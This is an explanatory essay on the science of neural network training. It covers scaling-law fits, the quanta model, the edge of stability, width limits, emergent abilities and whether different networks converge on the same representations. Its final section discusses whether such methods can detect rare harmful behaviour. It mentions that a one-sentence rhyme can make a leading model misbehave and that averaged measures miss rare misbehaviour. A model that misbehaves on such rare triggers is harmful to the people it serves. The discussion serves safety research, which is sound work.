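The loss of a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with the formula

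L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

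These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse.

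The table shows what both sets of constants predict for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for larger versions.

| | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the data | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Ten times both | 1.814 | 1.886 |

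In the re-fitted version, making the model ten times larger divides the second term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2. The term falls from 0.081 to 0.037, which lowers the loss by 0.045. This raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 14.5%, but requires about ten times as much computation. The published constants predict the same improvement from a larger model, but nearly twice as much from more data as the re-fitted constants do.

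This disagreement affects how a company should spend a large training budget. The published constants imply that it should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fitted ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla because two other analyses of their experiments gave roughly that ratio. The re-fit therefore brought the formula into agreement with evidence it had seemed to contradict, which is a good sign for the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the ratio stays near 20 under three ways of counting the models' parameters.

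Chinchilla was a test of the approach. It used about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The re-fitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and a slightly lower loss for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did predict text better on every part of a large test collection.

In 2020, based on an earlier scaling law, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that someone with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 3.2 times. They attribute part of the difference to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for short and long runs, which understated how well short runs could do. Kaplan's team had found a real regularity, but it held for a particular way of training.

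The newer formula has limits too. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size did not follow an exact power law as budgets grew, so extrapolating from small models to large ones was somewhat misleading. The two sets of constants also differ by 0.13 in E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. This difference is larger than the improvement in loss predicted under either set from making Chinchilla and its data ten times larger.

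### Deriving the law from separate skills

A formula can predict the loss without explaining why it follows a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive one from hypothetical parts of a network, which they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. The derivation works as follows:

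1. Rank the skills from most to least used. Suppose the k-th skill helps with a share p_k of all predictions, where p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1), and that each prediction needs only one skill.
2. Predictions have a loss of b before the network learns the relevant skill and a smaller loss of a afterwards.
3. The network learns the most used skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its loss is above a only for predictions that need a later skill, so L − a = (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).
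4. For large n, an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity approximates this sum. The integral is n^−α/α, so the excess loss L − a is proportional to n^−α.

If α is 1, for example, the most used skill helps with 61% of predictions, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. A network with the ten most used skills lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions. With 100 skills the share falls to 0.60%, and with 1,000 to 0.061%. Each tenfold increase in skills therefore cuts the excess loss by about a factor of ten.

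If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows a power law in N with the same exponent α. The exponent for data is different because rare skills need more text. If a network has to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the number of skills it can learn from D examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss follows a power law in D with exponent α/(α+1).

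Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which these assumptions hold. Each input specifies one of 500 subtasks and contains 100 binary digits. The correct answer depends on whether three of those digits, different for each subtask, have an odd or even sum. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, starting with the common ones, but their average loss fell smoothly along roughly the predicted power laws, which shows that a smooth macroscopic law can arise from many abrupt changes in the parts.

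It is less clear that language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models (an open family of language models) on about 10 million tokens. Predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at a certain model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions use many skills, or that there are no discrete skills. They say that the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest.

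Michaud and colleagues also looked for skills in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those for which a training step would change the parameters in similar directions. The tokens in many groups seemed to involve the same skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. From the largest group to the smallest, group size followed a power law in rank with an exponent of about −1.24. They had expected −1.08, because the Pythia models' loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of −0.083, and they estimated the uncertainty in their measurement at 0.2 or more.

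This agreement is weaker than it looks, because an exponent depends heavily on whether researchers first subtract the loss that no model can avoid. According to the re-fitted formula, going from 100 million to a billion parameters with unlimited data lowers the loss from 2.61 to 2.17. A plain power law through these two values has an exponent of 0.08, but the exponent in the formula is 0.35. If 0.35 is the right exponent, the groups should shrink as a power of −1.35, which is also within the uncertainty, so the measurement cannot distinguish between two exponents that differ by a factor of four.

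If α is 0.35, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.26 for data, but the re-fit gives 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which these two exponents are equal, but doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either.

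Even if the quanta model is right, it explains one power law by assuming another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) tries to derive the assumed power law, the one for subtasks, from more general assumptions about the data. In this version of the model, networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one by one.

### Geometry, crowding and the statistics of language

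Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explained scaling laws by the geometry of data. Images or sentences may vary in only a limited number of ways, so that they occupy a surface with d dimensions. Roughly, suppose a network divides this surface into N small regions and gives one answer for each. Halving the width of the regions takes twice as many of them in one dimension, but 1,024 times as many in ten. If the error is proportional to the width, the squared error is proportional to N^(−2/d), which gives a scaling exponent of 0.2 when d is ten. The argument doesn't assume that networks learn separate skills, but it requires a measurement of d.

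Another possible explanation is superposition, in which features overlap and interfere with each other. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the error from this interference, even if no feature is much more common than another. Yizhou Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that superposition can produce power laws in this way. If Cammarata's doubts about superposition are correct, this explanation would be less plausible. However, his evidence mainly concerns neurons, and features could still overlap in the running list of activations that layers add to.

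These explanations differ on what determines the exponents. In the quanta model, they depend on how often each skill is needed to predict the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that broad classes of networks share fixed exponents, and that changes to the data or architecture affect only the coefficients, such as A and B. Such exponents would resemble the critical exponents of fluids and magnets, which don't depend on chemistry.

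By contrast, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate an exponent from the text itself. They consider networks limited only by the amount of data. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−δ. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A network can learn to use a correlation only if it exceeds the noise, so the longest distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2δ)).

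Using more context also makes the next token easier to predict. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−γ. Combining the two relations shows that the excess loss should fall as

P^(−γ/(2δ)).

If δ were 1, a hundred times as much data would let the network use ten times as much context. Cagnetta and colleagues found γ to be about 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, so the excess loss would fall by a little over half.

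They compared their predictions with two types of network trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, and report very good agreement without fitting any free parameters. This is impressive, but the predictions still depend on some training, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly and they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns everything useful within its current range of context, which they expect to be false for shallow networks.

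Researchers could test whether the exponents are fixed or depend on the data by training the same kind of network on texts with very different statistics. Hoffmann and colleagues did something similar with web text and computer code, and found nearly the same balance between model size and data. But this balance depends only on the ratio of α to β, so both exponents could differ between the two datasets as long as their ratio stayed the same.

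Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they regard the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as a step toward this. Scaling laws, like Boyle's law in its early days, are useful even though theorists have not agreed on how to derive them. Several candidate derivations already exist.

### The edge of stability

Theorists have a better explanation for a second law, which concerns sharpness. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, or formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

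Consider first a loss with only one parameter, L = ½λx², where λ is the curvature and the best value of x is zero. The slope is λx. A training step with learning rate η (the number that sets the size of the step) changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. Suppose η is 0.1. If λ is 5, the error halves at each step. If λ is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so x overshoots zero but still gets closer to it. If λ is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. Training is unstable when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

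In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks can keep learning even when the learning rate is too large to keep 2/η well above the sharpness. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and computed every step from the full set of training images. For each learning rate, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value while the network kept learning. They called this the edge of stability. Someone who knows only the learning rate can therefore predict where the sharpness will settle in any of the three networks.

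Training doesn't diverge because the curvature can itself change. Suppose the loss is ½sx², where both x and the curvature s are parameters. A training step with learning rate η then lowers s by ½ηx², which is negligible while x is 0.01. If s rises above 2/η, x swings back and forth more and more widely. Once x reaches 2, each step with η = 0.1 lowers s by 0.2. When s falls back below 2/η, the swings shrink. In a real network something also pushes the sharpness upwards, so it hovers around 2/η.

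In 2022, Alex Damian and colleagues developed a general version of this account, which they called self-stabilization. It depends on the loss's third derivatives, which describe how the curvature changes from place to place. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues separated the oscillations from the slower movement beneath them and found that the slower path closely matches that of a network trained continuously with an added penalty on curvature. Their predictions agreed with measurements in realistic networks for several training methods. This is close to the kind of macroscopic law that learning mechanics aims for, because it replaces a jagged path with a smooth one that researchers can calculate.

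Theorists can prove that the sharpness rises in certain simple networks, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in ordinary ones. The clearest results are for training on all the data at once, while most people train on a small random batch at each step. Simon and colleagues say that researchers have comparable descriptions of training on random batches only in more specialised settings.

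### Networks with infinitely many neurons

Averaging can make a network simpler to describe as it gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, theorists can describe a layer by the distribution of its neurons without tracking each one, much as the two-chamber gas required only a count of molecules. The result depends on how they scale the weights as the network grows.

Suppose an output depends on n hidden neurons, each with an activation of 1 or −1 and an outgoing weight that starts at a random value of about 1. The output is the sum of their contributions multiplied by a factor. If the factor is 1/√n, the random contributions largely cancel and the output starts at a size of about 1. To change it by 1, training has to move each weight by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. If the factor is 1/n, the output of the same 10,000 neurons starts at about 0.01, and each weight has to move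 by about 1 to produce the same change.

The first case leads to the "lazy" regime. As the network gets wider, training changes the weights less, and the hidden neurons keep responding to almost the same things as before. Theorists can solve this case with the neural tangent kernel and accurately predict how well such a network will do on new data. But the network doesn't learn features, so the theory often overestimates how much data an ordinary network needs. The second case leads to the "rich" or feature-learning regime, in which the hidden neurons change substantially, and which is more realistic but much harder to solve.

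Finite networks show both regimes. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to copy the output of a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its neurons grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a large factor, the loss also fell, but the neurons hardly moved.

A researcher who examined the first network's neurons would find three clear groups that correspond to the parts of the network it had copied. The second network's neurons would look nearly as random as they did before training. Whether a reductionist has meaningful parts to find can therefore depend on a single number chosen in advance, and a theory of limits can predict which values make such parts likely.

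### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The theory of width has also solved a practical problem. Large models are too expensive to train many times, so companies want to choose the learning rate using small ones, but the best learning rate usually changes with width.

The stability rule shows why. Suppose n neurons each have an activation of 1, the output is the sum of their n outgoing weights, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss has curvature n in the direction that changes all the weights equally, so training is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/n. That limit is 0.02 for 100 neurons and 0.0002 for 10,000. A learning rate that worked well in the small network would make the large one diverge.

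If researchers instead set the learning rate to η₀/n, the same η₀ works at both widths. Greg Yang and Edward Hu generalised this into maximal update parameterization, which sets each such quantity to a constant times a power of the width, with the powers chosen so that the network keeps learning features however wide it becomes. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested it on transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the new scaling, so a search on a narrow network gave a good value for a wide one.

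This is among the most useful results of learning mechanics because engineers can use it to choose settings before they train the large model. The theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well, however. It describes the limit of infinite width, while the networks people train have widths far smaller than their number of training examples. The method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths. More recent studies suggest that a few statistics of the network converge quickly and largely determine those settings.

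### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A company cannot use a forecast of the loss or a good learning rate to predict when a model will be able to do a particular task. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022 with what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes these as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of computation. Typically, models do no better than random guessing up to some scale and much better beyond it. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some programming tasks.

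In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent. It then gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time at 50% per token, 11% at 80%, and 60% at 95%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the probability per token improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced such scores with smoother ones, the jumps they examined largely disappeared.

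This explains many of the jumps well, but it doesn't make the abilities easier to forecast. Someone who needs a working program cares whether the whole program is correct, so the score that jumps may be the one that matters. Predicting that score requires knowing how the probability per token will change on that task, and the average loss doesn't contain this information. If a skill is needed for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005. Making Chinchilla ten times larger should lower the average by about 90 times as much.

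Some sudden changes may also be real. In the artificial task with 500 subtasks, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply, and only the average was smooth. Michaud and colleagues found a few tokens in ordinary text whose loss also seemed to drop sharply, but they had only one model of each size, so some of these drops may be noise. They suggest training several models of each size from different random starts. If the loss on a token still dropped abruptly when averaged over those models, noise would be an unlikely explanation.

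### Forecasting performance on particular tasks

Researchers have had mixed results extending scaling laws to performance on specific tasks. Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher but did worse on four of the 57 subjects in a large multiple-choice exam. In college mathematics, it scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%. A difference this small in one subject could easily be chance, but it shows that a slightly lower loss guarantees little about the score on any single test.

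*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews this work and describes forecasts for individual tasks as substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of the loss. Accuracy often follows a simple power law in computation when one team trains a series of models under controlled conditions, but the trends frequently fail across models that different companies trained in different ways. Training models on material similar to a test can make their scores more predictable, but it also makes the cause of an improvement harder to identify.

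One common way to forecast accuracy is to predict the loss from the amount of computation, and then the accuracy from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that accuracy follows many different curves as the loss falls, improving steadily on some tasks, leveling off on others, and getting worse on a few. The paper therefore trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the loss.

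If a macroscopic variable is closed, adding small-scale information to it should not improve predictions. The improvement therefore suggests that average loss is not enough to predict performance on a task. But the new method also replaces a simple curve with a much more flexible one, which could explain the improvement instead. To test this, researchers would need to give the same flexible method only the average loss and see how much worse it did. The method also doesn't provide a simple law, since it predicts the behaviour of one network using another that people don't understand either.

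Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability differently, by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text. Under the quanta model, this frequency determines how large a network has to be, or how much data it needs, before it learns the skill. But to estimate the frequency, researchers first have to identify the skill and recognise the text that calls for it, and they can't do either using the total loss.

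## Do different networks end up with the same internal structure?

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability from how often its skill is needed, which works only if different networks learn the same skills. Reductionism and the search for emergent simplicity both depend on this kind of universality. Reductionists would have to start again with each new model if every network had its own circuits, and there would be no general law to find if networks had no regularities in common.

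*Interpretability through two lenses* cites similar training paths as evidence of convergence, but these paths track only the networks' outputs. They are weak evidence of similar internal structure, since even the two-neuron networks A and B had the same outputs but different activations.

### Many networks, one path through training

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, training method and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, producing 151,407 snapshots.

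Networks with different architectures have different weights, so the researchers compared predictions instead. The training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 images in ten classes, so a snapshot's predictions amount to 450,000 independent numbers. The researchers measured the distance between two snapshots on one image by multiplying their probabilities for each class, taking the square root of each product, adding up the roots and taking the negative logarithm of the sum. If one snapshot gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.07. If one gives them 99% and 1%, and the other gives them 1% and 99%, the distance is 1.6.

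A three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure in these distances, and a 50-dimensional one preserved 98%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones with a similar architecture, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path too.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because every network starts near a state in which all ten classes are equally likely, and every network that trains well ends near the correct answers. But there are many routes between these points, and none of the networks took the shortest one, which would require improving on all images at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that this may be because networks learn easy images first.

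The paths differed more on new images, where three dimensions preserved 63% of the structure. Architecture made the largest difference, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. Most details of the training method mattered little. The networks therefore share a common path, but it varies somewhat with architecture.

### Diffusion models that draw the same picture

The agreement is even more striking among diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared models with different architectures, training losses, sampling procedures and kinds of noise, and found that they produced similar images when given the same starting noise.

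Kadkhodaie et al. (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on parts of a dataset that had no images in common. When each part was large enough, both networks learned nearly the same rule for removing noise, and the images they generated were not copies from the training set.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a simple explanation. For much of the denoising process, a trained model does roughly what it would do if the data were Gaussian, with the same averages and covariances as the real images. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 20. If the noisy pixel reads 140, the best estimate of its true value is halfway back to the average, or 120. For a model trained on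 the other half of the dataset, where the average might be 101, the estimate is 120.5. Two large samples from the same source have nearly the same averages and covariances, so models trained on them produce nearly the same picture.

This is a good example of emergent simplicity, because a few statistics of the data account for much of what two complicated networks do. It doesn't show that the networks contain the same circuits.

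### An equation for a token's path

Before writing the essay on two lenses, Sarfati looked for a law inside language models. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Sarfati, Liu and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and ran thousands of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. After each layer, they recorded the 1,024 activations for the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. These activations give a position in a 1,024-dimensional space, so each passage traces a path from layer to layer.

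The paths formed a bundle. When the researchers kept only the 256 most important directions after each layer, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the originals, with an average error of about a tenth of the difference between predictions for unrelated passages. But the important directions rotate from layer to layer, so the researchers could not simply delete the same 768 directions from every layer.

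To predict a token's position τ layers after layer t, Sarfati and colleagues used the equation

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ).

Here x is the token's position. Reading from right to left, R(t)ᵀ finds its coordinates along the main directions of the whole bundle at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by as much as the bundle has stretched, and R(t + τ) places the result along the bundle's new directions. If a token has coordinates 3 and 1, and the bundle doubles in width along its first direction only, the new coordinates are 6 and 1. The last term, w, is Gaussian noise, and its variance in each dimension is

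0.64 e^(0.18(t + τ)).

This grows by about 20% per layer, from 5.5 at layer 12 to 48 at layer 24.

As a test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell real positions from ones predicted without the noise. Its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, while guessing would give 50%. The equation failed for a version of GPT-2 with random weights, so it describes something training produces. Among other trained models, it held for Llama 2 7B, with noise that grows by about 31% per layer, and for Mistral 7B and two smaller Llama models except at the last layer. The form of the equation therefore carries over between models better than its constants do.

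The law is less compact than it looks. Two numbers describe the noise, but each layer also needs its own set of 1,024 perpendicular directions, which takes about 524,000 numbers to specify. The noise isn't random, since GPT-2 computes every position deterministically. It stands for everything that a linear rule based on the last token's position leaves out, including the information that the layers take from other tokens. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that the meaning of a passage lies in these individual deviations. If so, the equation describes what passages have in common but omits most of what determines the model's output.

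Later studies also found that language models use relatively few dimensions, though the number varies a lot. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), 40 dimensions captured only about half of the variance as a model moved from sentence to sentence. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports low-dimensional paths in every model it tested. But two models can both use few dimensions without having the same internal structure.

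### Do pictures and words have the same neighbours?

Researchers can test whether networks represent inputs in the same way by comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for vision models and language models. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

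Their test used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance gives about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, up to 0.16, which means that only 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike.

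"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The paper also proves a result for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one image and one phrase. If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%, they appear together twice as often as chance would predict. Some training methods lead a network to represent two things as more similar when the logarithm of this ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is higher. In the idealised world, the ratios are the same for images and words, so a network trained on images with these methods learns the same similarities as one trained on words.

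The one-to-one assumption does not hold in the real world. Huh and colleagues note that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that many different photographs fit the caption "a red car".

### How much of the similarity comes from the measure

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Wider networks can score higher because some measures add up millions of correlations between activations, and even unrelated activations correlate slightly by chance (typically about 0.03 with 1,024 examples). Deeper networks can score higher because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each offer 576 chances to find a good match by luck.

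Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image had a random one, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then measured how far the real score s exceeded a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

corrected score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

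Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall arrangement of the examples. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the shared-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

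Even this may overstate the similarity. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

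A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give, so the agreement is real, but it is mostly about broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed steady as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they think the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was coarse too. When Koepke and colleagues judged language models' ability by reasoning tests, recent models did not continue the trend towards better alignment.

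Their results are more encouraging for someone who studies only language models. They gave six language models detailed descriptions of images from the same class and measured which descriptions each model treated as more alike. These similarity measurements had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between models from different families.

The debate was still open in October 2026, when *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) pointed out that earlier experiments had not compared coarse and fine agreement under the same conditions. The paper uses four measures to address this.

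### Data, training or measurement

Networks might look alike because they learn from similar data, because people build and train them in similar ways, or because the measure exaggerates the similarity. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If the data cause the agreement, networks with different designs should agree when they learn from the same source, and agree less when their sources contain different information. The diffusion models fit this prediction well. So does Huh and colleagues' finding that more detailed captions made language models agree better with vision models. However, Koepke and colleagues found that the improvement levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

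Two networks can agree because of a pattern in their training data that doesn't always hold in the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old puzzle from philosophy, to such cases. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training images, two networks might agree because both represent cows, or because both represent grass. Measures based on correlations can't tell these cases apart.

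If design and training are responsible for the similarity, networks with the same architecture should resemble each other more than networks with different ones, even when all are trained on the same data, and Mao and colleagues found that they do. Some of the similarity might exist before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that learning makes representations less similar.

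It seems at least as likely that untrained networks resemble each other because they read the same text. A network with random weights roughly preserves the similarities already present in its input, much as a random projection does. Trained networks change the input far more, so they can differ in more ways. If so, 0.612 could still reflect a lot of shared learning.

If the similarity is an artifact of the measure, it should shrink when researchers correct for the similarity found in shuffled pairs, and it should depend on the width of the networks or the number of examples. Such an artifact explains much of the apparent global convergence between vision and language models. It doesn't explain the similarity between the diffusion models, since people can see that their images match.

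*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so two networks could agree on one set of test images and disagree on another. To separate the explanations, researchers could train networks with every combination of several designs and datasets, then compare all of them on the same inputs against a shuffled baseline.

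### Two ways to add

Researchers can't tell from a similarity score whether two networks compute an answer the same way, but they can check directly in very small networks. The modular addition network placed numbers on circles and added their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and reports that similar networks often learn a different one, the Pizza algorithm.

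On an ordinary clock face, 8 + 6 is 2. The number 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. The Clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines to add these angles. The Pizza algorithm first finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, so it only has to average them. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so later layers can find the answer by identifying that line.

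The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Using several circles can solve this, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Many networks contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm. As the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms.

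Whether these count as different solutions depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as 9, 17 and 25, and several circles together narrow it to one.

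Researchers found the same mixture of agreement and variation in a broader class of tasks called group operations, such as working out the combined result of two shuffles of five cards. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks turn each shuffle into matrices whose products match the combined shuffles. Mathematicians can list the basic sets of matrices that work for a given group. The networks drew on this list, but the sets they used and the order in which they learned them varied between training runs. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and explained them through smaller groups of shuffles instead. Researchers may therefore disagree about which family of solutions the networks share, even when they agree on the task.

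Networks that learn modular addition can differ a lot even within one family. There are 56 possible frequencies for numbers modulo 113, and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. Someone who has explained one network that uses the Clock algorithm knows to look for circles in the next, but still has to find out which frequencies it uses. Deleting frequency 14 badly damages the network that Nanda and colleagues studied but doesn't affect a network that never learned to use it.

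## Can either strategy reveal rare or harmful behaviour in a particular model?

Anyone releasing a model needs to know how it behaves, even on rare inputs, and similarities between networks may reveal little about this. Some readers of *Interpretability through two lenses* thought the law Sarfati hopes for was too coarse. One of them expected harmful behaviour to come from narrow exploits and odd correlations, rather than from one quantity drifting past a threshold. This reader argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can make a leading model misbehave, a variable that averages over millions of parameters is "blind to the event we need to prevent".

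The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and misbehaving raises the loss on that input by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005. If the loss typically varies by about 1 from one input to the next, measuring the average this precisely would take around 40 billion inputs. Yet a model that handles 100 million requests a day would misbehave about 100 times in that day. Harmful behaviour may also not raise the loss at all, since the loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how much damage it does.

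Decomposition has a similar problem. Suppose researchers have explained 99% of what a model computes on ordinary inputs, and the model misbehaves on 0.0001% of inputs. The unexplained 1% could contain 10,000 behaviours that rare. Researchers who isolate a circuit by discarding whatever hardly affects the average loss could easily discard the part that causes the misbehaviour.

But decomposition has one advantage. The weights that produce a rare behaviour are always in the model, so a researcher could in principle find them without knowing which input triggers it. Someone who only measures outputs learns nothing about the behaviour until they happen to try such an input.

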